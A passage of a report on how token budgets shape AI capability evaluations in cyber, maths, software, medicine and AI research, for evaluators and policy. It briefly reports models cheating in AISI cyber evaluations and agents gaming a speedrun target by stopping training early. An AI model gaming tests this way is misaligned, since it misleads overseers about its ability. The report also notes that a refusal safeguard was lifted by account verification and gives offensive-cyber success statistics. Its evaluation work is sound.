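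The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the follow-up found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If horizons at the smaller budget were still doubling every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling about every three months. Using the small-budget trend to forecast when models will reach a threshold will therefore give too late a date for users with large budgets, and the error will grow with every new generation.

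The steeper trend depends on AISI's least certain measurements. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. The later estimates come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task, but the answer then depends partly on the penalty the analyst chose.

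The two-hour figure for the frontier also needs care, because it is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the long tasks at 2.5 million tokens. It probably describes the fitted trend across several models, with Mythos Preview well above it. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. There is good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon, but the factor of seven and the 60% are not precise.

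### The simulated corporate network

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a path of 32 steps from initial access to full control. Each run is scored by the number of steps the model completes, so an unfinished run still gets a score.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completion in April 2026. Later results cover GPT-5.5, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested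 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model in the table had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
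| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |

No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a pre-deployment evaluation at 2.5 or even 10 million would have found zero completions for all six models in this table. At those smaller budgets, none of them would have crossed a threshold defined as "completes a simulated network attack without help", but four would have crossed it at the larger one.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. Two equally able models would often score as far apart as 3 and 6 completions out of ten. Even a low completion rate is a concern, because an attacker can repeat the attempt. If Kimi K3's true rate is about one in ten, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack on a target like this, provided that failed attempts do not alert anyone. When UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment in July 2026, Moonshot planned to release the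 model's weights within days. Nobody can limit how many runs a person makes once they have the weights on their own machines.

AISI has made somewhat different claims about whether these models were still improving at 100 million tokens. In April, it said that Mythos Preview's performance kept rising up to that limit and that it expected further gains beyond. In May, when it reported the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5, it again said that performance would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But McFadyen and colleagues classed the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint as having reached a plateau. Of the five models they examined on the network, the only other one on a plateau was Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, which seemed to lack the ability to get further. The other three were still rising at the limit.

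The criterion is the same one point per tenfold increase, which is strict here. With 32 steps and five runs, one extra step in a single run raises the average score by about 0.6 points, enough to count as growth if it happens in the last doubling of the budget. A plateau therefore means that no run of Mythos Preview got a step further between 50 and 100 million tokens. This is partly a ceiling effect, since runs that had completed all 32 steps could not improve. The unfinished runs were presumably stuck on something that more tokens did not solve. The measured plateau is better evidence about this checkpoint than the general expectation of further gains. It does not show that GPT-5.5 or later models would stop there too, and separate new attempts could still succeed where these runs stalled.

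AISI reports that, at developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro fell short of the older Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble following a long plan. On the narrow tasks, AISI matched each open model with a closed model of similar ability at 2.5 million tokens per task. The matches were the same at 50 million, so the larger budget did not help the open models catch up.

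The network is also an easier target than most real companies. The model starts with access to it, and the network has a path to full control by design, no defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The scores may need another correction, because in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run may give a model more chances to find an unintended shortcut, so testers should review late successes before counting them.

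Newer models have improved on other tests, but the improvement is hard to interpret without published budgets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It gives no token or turn limit, although AISI had asked testers to publish these limits in its account of a joint study with Irregular. Astra may have lacked the ability to solve the other 140 challenges, or it may have needed a larger budget.

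### Attack and defence

Defenders can use larger budgets too, so it matters whether they gain as much from them as attackers do. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same kind of agent on attack and defence. The attack tasks were Cybench, a public set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. For defence, the agent searched a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past intrusions, and earned points for correct answers. Each agent could spend up to $2.10 per task and did not know its limit. The researchers then replayed the finished runs and counted any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

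| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 and V4 Flash gained much more from extra spending on attack tasks than on defence tasks. When the researchers gave V4 Flash new defence runs with a limit of $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the range of chance. Their explanation is that extra money on attack tasks pays for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, while on defence it often pays for more searches after the agent has already overlooked the record that mattered. Lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in the defence test learned when an answer was wrong and then received a hint.

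GPT-5.5 does not fit this pattern. It gained about seven points on defence and under three on attack, where it had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80. A model's gain from extra spending therefore depends on how close it is to the maximum score. The defence results also have flaws that would make any curve look flat. Given only the question and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, which suggests that they remembered answers from an old public dataset. Recalling an answer costs almost nothing. A limit of 250 messages per run also stopped 14 of V4 Flash's 93 runs at the higher budget, compared with 8 at the lower one, so some of the extra money may have gone unspent.

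The study supports the AISI finding that larger budgets improve results on attack tasks, using public tasks and much lower spending. Its evidence that defenders gain less is weak because it comes from 31 questions in a single dataset.

Kassianik and colleagues also recorded a change in score that was larger than any in the table and unrelated to budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4% on the attack tasks because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, the model scored 87.2%. The researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs, but the first score clearly measured the model's safeguards and gave little information about its ability.

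## Controlled experiments in software, mathematics, medicine and biology

To see how far the effect of larger budgets extends beyond hacking, McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models in a single scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

Two of the benchmarks cover software. In TerminalBench 2.0 the agent works at a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro is a set of real software engineering problems. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has questions from many academic fields, and the researchers removed the multiple-choice ones so that a model could not guess the answer. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a second model scores against criteria that physicians wrote.

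Each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, or on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gain, across all models and both kinds of run, when the budget rises from the largest that published tests usually allow to the one used in this experiment.

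| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

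The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly the same size, but the first took ten times the usual token budget and the second took 78 times. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore raises the score on Humanity's Last Exam only about half as much as on FrontierMath.

The FrontierMath figure is also the less certain of the two. A gain of 11.7 points on twelve problems is less than one and a half extra problems solved per model. The problems are public, and the researchers warn that newer models may have seen some of them in training. Still, the pattern across model generations fits the cyber results. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets.

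On Humanity's Last Exam, all six models kept improving up to at least the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of them levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

### Why two figures for software disagree

In its summary of this research, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Whether that means 25 percentage points or a quarter more tasks solved, it is far more than the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table.

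The figures differ because they are measured from different starting budgets. TerminalBench limits time, not tokens, and its limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own agents had used between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens by the time these limits would have stopped them, and they measured the gain from 7.3 million. But the median time limit is only 15 minutes, so for most tasks a published test allows a budget closer to 0.9 million. AISI started from 1 million.

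Success on these software tasks rises substantially between 1 million and 7 million tokens and much less after that. A tester who stopped at 1 million would therefore miss a lot, while one who stopped at 16 million would miss little. Readers often cannot tell which kind of test produced a published score, because 42 of the 61 published sources that the researchers reviewed on these benchmarks and the cyber tasks gave no token limit.

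METR also reports that its 2025 study of time horizons gave models token limits high enough "to reach a plateau in success rate" on software tasks. This claim applies to the models of early 2025 and the tasks in that study. On TerminalBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving slightly at 10 million tokens, by the same lenient test they used for cyber tasks. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

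Performance on much longer software tasks may not plateau at the same token budget. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark, over thirty times the SWE-Bench Pro limit, and made progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks. Since this compares a new model with older ones, some of the progress may be due to better training rather than the larger budget. But it shows that a current agent can make use of a billion tokens, and that a plateau at 30 million on shorter tasks does not establish what the same agent could do on a week-long one.

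### Reach, reliability and efficiency

As on the cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues divided the gains of newer models into three parts.

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, counting only tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that a successful run uses, again only on tasks within reach.

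They then estimated how each measure changed with release date. The table converts their estimates into the change between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
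| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Progress on most of the benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. METR cites this as a reason to doubt that an older model can always catch up by spending more tokens.

"Out of reach" here means that the model did not solve the task within 5 to 30 million tokens, and it might solve some of those tasks with 100 million. The evidence for a real limit is strongest where the older model's curve had already flattened, as it had for Opus 4 and GPT-5 on FrontierMath.

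AISI's broader claim, that newer models gain more from each increase in budget, also holds better on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether newer models' curves rose more steeply once the models had begun to succeed. The link between steepness and release date was very strong on the cyber tasks, fairly strong on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. With only six models per benchmark outside cyber, even the fairly strong links could be partly due to chance.

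### One long run or ten short ones

The same runs also show whether a given budget solves more tasks in one long attempt or in several shorter ones. For each total budget, the researchers compared one run that used all of it with ten runs that each used a tenth, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
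|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

On the three benchmarks where an agent works with tools, splitting the budget into several short runs gave worse results than one long run until the total budget was close to the limit. An agent that has to explore a codebase makes little progress on a tenth of a small budget. On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where the models had no tools, splitting the budget helped almost from the start.

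Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several short runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with a single long run. Repeated short runs are therefore becoming a worse substitute for long ones, at least on tasks of this kind. For a tester who can use only one approach, the better choice depends on the type of task.

On HealthBench, a single run gained almost nothing from a budget hundreds of times larger, yet ten short runs raised success by 28 points. This is partly because of how the researchers counted success. HealthBench scores answers from 0 to 1, and for this comparison they treated any score above the median, 0.38, as a success. Ten answers of varying quality will often include one above the median, even if the extra tokens don't make the model's answers any better.

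Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably also due to grading error. The grader was an older, cheap model, GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers checked it against two stronger models, it scored 17% of the HealthBench answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, but this is true only of an average. A best-of-ten comparison favors answers that were scored too high, as heavy sampling does with any imperfect checker. The same check on Humanity's Last Exam found one wrong answer marked correct in 2,186, so that gain is sound.

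### When nobody can mark the answer

In half of the runs in this experiment, the model received reliable feedback on whether its answers were right. Many users don't have such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers after the first raised success by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success.

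On FrontierMath, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. Feedback from an outside marker added so little probably because the models had Python and could test candidate answers themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

Even the runs without feedback somewhat overstate a model's performance, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, while a user with no answer key has to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.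 A small pilot suggested that another model could pick the best answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

How far these results carry over therefore depends on what the user can check. A programmer can run the code, and an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, so the runs with feedback are a fair guide for both. For someone who asks an expert question and cannot judge the reply, the first or last answer of a run without feedback is a better measure. A well-funded group that employs specialists falls in between, because the specialists can rule out the worst answers without knowing which of the rest is right. A test meant to cover all these users needs results from both kinds of run.

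### Large budgets on single problems

The benchmarks above use a few million tokens on each of many tasks. Mathematicians and AI companies have used far more on individual unsolved problems.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of this kind in September. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps an online catalogue of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that he considered significant, difficult and still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

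Epoch AI ran five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave a pre-release version of Astra further attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
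| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped each of those runs. Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run, and it solved those two every time. The test with a $300 limit therefore missed problems that the model could solve only some of the time and for a little more money.

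All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The total comes to roughly $44,000 per solved problem, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. A particular result costs hundreds of dollars if the chosen problem happens to be solvable, but someone who doesn't know which problems are solvable also pays for failed attempts at the others. Epoch AI cautions that these extra runs were not a systematic test of scaling, since budgets, setups and numbers of attempts all varied.

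Those 172 failures did not show that the problems were beyond AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Because OpenAI did not follow Epoch AI's protocol, its results cannot show whether Astra would have found the same proofs with more money.

The Lean requirement also uses part of the budget. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalise a known result that Lean's library lacked. With $300 to spend, a model could find a correct argument and run out of money before formalising it.

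After checking the first proof, OpenAI ran its models on the unit distance problem again with varying amounts of compute and plotted how often they succeeded. Such a curve shows how quickly a rare success becomes routine as compute increases. Once a dangerous ability has appeared at a high budget, a safety tester could use the same method to find the smallest budget at which it appears with some regularity. The curve cannot show how many other open problems the models would solve at the same budget, because OpenAI chose this one after a model had already solved it.

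Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, similarly complain that companies announce their successes in AI mathematics but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Readers then know that a result is possible but not how likely it was or what it cost, the two things a capability curve is meant to show.

### AI research and the expenditure horizon

AI companies also worry about models that can speed up AI research. Pass-or-fail tests lose information about this ability, because research often consists of making something a few percent better. METR (2026) proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person with the same amount of money would make equal progress on improving something. The agent makes more progress on budgets below the horizon, and the person does on budgets above it.

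METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement. After METR corrected the model's estimates, which were too low, both methods suggested that a 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

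METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve a record from March 2026. The budget covered tokens and experiments, with experiments taking 70–90% of it in most runs. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make some progress, but it disappeared when METR measured their solutions again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will pick some that were merely lucky.

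The newer models did better, and their progress continued roughly log-linearly as spending reached thousands of dollars. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. The cyber tasks showed the same difference between generations.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the shape of the curves. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, which is more than METR spent on any one run. METR notes that the ranking of the models hardly changes across these assumptions. It also says its setup was wasteful, though it doubts a cheaper one would have led to larger speedups.

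The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. He called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the target, for example by stopping training the first time a measurement reached it. He judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. A larger budget also produces more results of this kind, so testers who use continuous scores need to check the best ones again, as METR did.

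METR explains the shape of the curve with an analogy to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the apples. It picks those quickly and cheaply and then has little left to do, so running it twice does not double the improvement. A person is slower but can reach more of them.

A small test budget can overstate this ability, the opposite of its effect in hacking. A test at $1,000 would show Opus 4.8 ahead of a person with the same money, and a test at $10,000 would show it behind. Neither result alone would show whether the model could replace researchers. METR suggests checking whether the performance curves for agents and people cross as spending rises. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every level of spending, across all areas of AI research, many companies would count that as automated AI research under their safety policies.

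None of the six models was close to that. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, so a horizon of a few thousand dollars is small. The runs are already dated because, as The Decoder notes, they leave out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 shows how much models can improve in a year.

### Biology and chemistry

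The dangers that most worry governments include help with biological and chemical weapons, and the experiments above provide little direct evidence about them. McFadyen and colleagues included no weapons-related tasks in either field, and the most expensive runs were all in mathematics and software. HealthBench is the closest of their benchmarks, because it also depends on knowledge of living things and on advice that the model cannot test.

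The HealthBench plateau fits AISI's view that larger budgets help little where feedback is weak or absent. When a model has to advise a patient in one reply, its answer depends on whether it knows the relevant medicine. Much the same is true when someone asks a chatbot for a laboratory protocol. If this view is right, a model that fails such questions at 16,000 tokens would mostly fail them at 10 million too, and a single modest budget would be enough to test it on them.

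There are several reasons not to rely on that reading, the most basic being that the models hardly used the larger budget. A second model ended any run in which three submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer. This rule stopped every HealthBench run without feedback and 99.5% of those with feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the models soon settled on an answer, but not what they would have achieved with 10 million tokens of productive work.

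The models also had no tools. Somebody planning laboratory work could give an agent scientific papers, databases, software for analysing molecules and the results of failed experiments. Each of these gives the agent more to reason about or a way to catch mistakes, and larger budgets helped elsewhere under those conditions. A plateau in a conversation without tools does not show that an agent working on a project for days, with results coming back from the laboratory, would also plateau.

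HealthBench may be unable to tell these models apart. At the largest budget, the newest models scored hardly better than the oldest, although they were clearly better on the other four benchmarks. The researchers list limited knowledge, a grader that no longer distinguishes good answers from better ones, and an unsuitable scaffold as possible causes, but their data cannot separate them. If the grader is the cause, the plateau reflects a limit of the test rather than of the models' medical ability.

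Results on Humanity's Last Exam give a reason to expect some gains in knowledge-heavy fields. Models also answered its questions without tools, and success still rose by 8 points with a larger budget and no feedback. Its questions have short, exact answers that a model can derive in several ways and compare, while HealthBench rewards complete and careful advice. Biology and chemistry include both kinds of task. The question of which step in a procedure failed has a definite answer, so a larger budget may help much more with that than with a request for general guidance.

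Ten short runs on HealthBench raised the chance of at least one good answer, though longer runs did not. The grading was noisy, but the gain was probably partly real. In weapons-related work, the value of that good answer would depend on the user's ability to recognize it. A chemist might rule out most wrong suggestions just by reading them, but a novice could not. A biological or chemical test that reports only the average answer will miss this difference, and one that reports only the best of ten will overstate the danger from novices.

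## Comparisons of released models and of inference prices

The controlled experiments tested a few models at many budgets but did not group them by training compute, so they cannot show how far a cap on training limits what inference can add. Public leaderboards suit that question better because they list scores for hundreds of models, often with the tokens each one used, though usually at only a few settings per model. Ruiloba Portilla analysed such scores in August 2026. His analysis does not necessarily reflect the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted his fellowship.

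### Scores grouped by training compute

He took scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. His main comparisons use GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), the AIME mathematics exam, Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test he sorted the runs into eight bands by output tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then drew separate curves for each half order of magnitude of training compute and for each half-year of release.

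For models from every half-year, the gains from extra tokens shrank as the budget grew, and beyond some budget scores stopped rising or fell. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores peaked at larger budgets than those of older models. The gain per token showed no consistent trend over time. Groups of models trained with more compute scored higher at every budget.

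The high-compute groups may do better partly because their models are newer. Newer models tend to have more training compute, but they also have better data and methods, and Ruiloba Portilla had too few runs to separate models by compute, tokens and release date at once. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) collects cases in which model size mattered little. In one, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, although it has only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits better data and optimisation.

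Hooker's examples compare individual models, and a large model can be old or badly trained. Averaging the ten best models in each group is a fairer way to judge a training cap, because the model to worry about is the best one the cap allows. But her examples also show that the best model under a fixed cap improves from year to year, even if nobody spends more on inference.

### The exchange rate recalculated

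To find how much inference replaces a given amount of training, Ruiloba Portilla used each group's curve to find how many tokens its models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He concluded that using one order of magnitude less training compute takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference.

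His two token counts give a figure lower than 1.4. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, or 1.16 OOMs. A rate of 1.4 would mean 25 times the tokens, or about 2.8 million. He gives this comparison in his appendix as the source of the 1.4, so the figures should agree.

The correction makes inference a better substitute for training than he reported. At 1.4, each OOM of inference replaces 0.71 OOMs of training, close to the 0.7 in Ord's rule. At 1.16, it replaces 0.86. The model in Ord's example, with 10,000 times the usual inference, would perform like one trained with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four or five times the figure from his rule. The new rate is still within Ord's range of 0.5 to 1, but it no longer matches the value he chose.

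Neither figure is precise, because each compute group spans half an order of magnitude. Two models from groups labelled 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could differ in training compute by as little as 0.5 OOMs or as much as 1.5, so the same token counts could give anything from 0.8 to 2.3 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. Averaging ten models makes the extremes unlikely, but the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the errors are large enough to affect the ratio. On the long-document test, he found about one OOM of inference per OOM of training.

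Token counts also overstate the computation needed to make up for less training with more inference, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under a common rule of thumb, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute is about a third of the size. Generating 14 times as many tokens with it would take about 4.5 times the computation. Real models depart from this rule, but a user who pays for computing power would probably pay less for the substitution than the token counts suggest.

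His broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because it depends more on the plateaus than on the rate. If scores stop rising at some budget, a low exchange rate helps a small model only up to that budget. The correction matters more to anyone using his figure to decide how far below a danger level to set a training cap, because a tenfold cut in permitted training can be offset with about 14 times the tokens, not 25.

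### Two models released together

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so comparing them avoids the problem of age. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute. Each has a reasoning effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. The larger model scored higher at every budget on the benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla examined.

The value of extra tokens varied with the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally larger on harder benchmarks.

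He takes this to mean that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. But his data suggest the opposite for a model whose training is capped. If the larger model gains more from each extra token on hard tasks, the gap between the two widens as both use more tokens, and the smaller model cannot close it by reasoning for longer. This reading supports training caps better than his does.

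The evidence is still thin. He describes three effort settings, but his appendix shows that he calculated the gains from only two, low and high. Two points always fit a straight line, so this comparison cannot reveal a plateau. The ratio of 5.15 is also fragile. It is large because it divides by a small gain, and it could change a lot if the smaller model answered a few questions differently.

### The case for keeping training caps

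Ruiloba Portilla argues that if plateaus persist, the amount of training compute limits what inference can achieve, and developers must train a larger model to exceed that limit. He accepts that inference can considerably raise a model's ability up to that point, and thinks training thresholds should allow for this.

He is more worried about a different use of inference, which Ord also described. A developer can run a model with a large inference budget to produce high-quality reasoning, train a model of similar size on that reasoning to do the same work in a few steps, and then repeat the process. A cap on training FLOP would not cover the inference used to produce the data unless the cap were written to include it.

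His evidence that developers do this is circumstantial. Compared with the size that an established formula recommends for their training compute, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months, and developers have trained them on more text. Smaller models cost less to run, which would help developers produce large amounts of training data but would also help them serve millions of customers, so the trend does not show which reason they had.

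He notes that the data are sparse, that the tests lean towards science and questions with checkable answers, and that tokens measure computation only roughly. He also did not examine repeated sampling, so his plateaus apply to how long a model thinks in one run, not to what someone could get from a thousand runs and a way to check them.

### Why public scores flatten while hacking scores keep rising

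Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every period, but AISI found most recent models still improving at 50 million tokens on hacking tasks. Much of the disagreement arises because each AISI curve follows one model as its budget grows, while his curves join up different models. Joining up different models can produce a plateau, or even a fall, that no single model shows.

Suppose one model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens per question and 70% with 40,000, while a better and less wordy model scores 80% with 5,000 and 85% with 20,000. Both models improve with more tokens, but the best score falls from 85% at 20,000 tokens to 70% at 40,000, because only the weaker model uses that many. His method can produce this effect, since the models that wrote the most were often not the best. Averaging the top ten runs in a band reduces the problem only if the band contains enough good models.

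The number of tokens in his data is also not a budget in AISI's sense. A reasoning-effort setting influences how long a model thinks, but the model stops when it has an answer, so raising the setting may change little. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how soon higher settings can stop helping. Given only the original bug report, an agent solved one coding task 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at both high and maximum effort. Agents solved most of the study's other tasks nearly every time at any setting. A test on such tasks would find a plateau because they are too easy, and would give no information about harder ones.

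The two kinds of study also cover very different budgets. The 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA comparison are the total for all 198 questions, or at most about 8,000 output tokens per question. One of AISI's simulated attacks could use 100 million tokens, but that figure includes reread text, which the GPQA counts leave out. In the runs behind *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up 2.5–3.6% of all tokens, though about half the cost. If AISI's agents had a similar mix, 100 million tokens would include about 3 million of output, still several hundred times as much as the models wrote per GPQA question.

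Controlled experiments on similar tasks support him. Most of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested also levelled off on HealthBench and, without feedback, on Humanity's Last Exam. Those models had no tools, whereas an agent attacking a network keeps receiving new information to act on.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plateau. METR describes a common practice of reporting the score at the point where the curve's slope drops below a chosen value, and notes that this score is undefined if the curve never flattens. McFadyen and colleagues use a lenient test of one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a curve that gains two points counts as still rising, though it looks nearly flat on Ruiloba Portilla's graphs.

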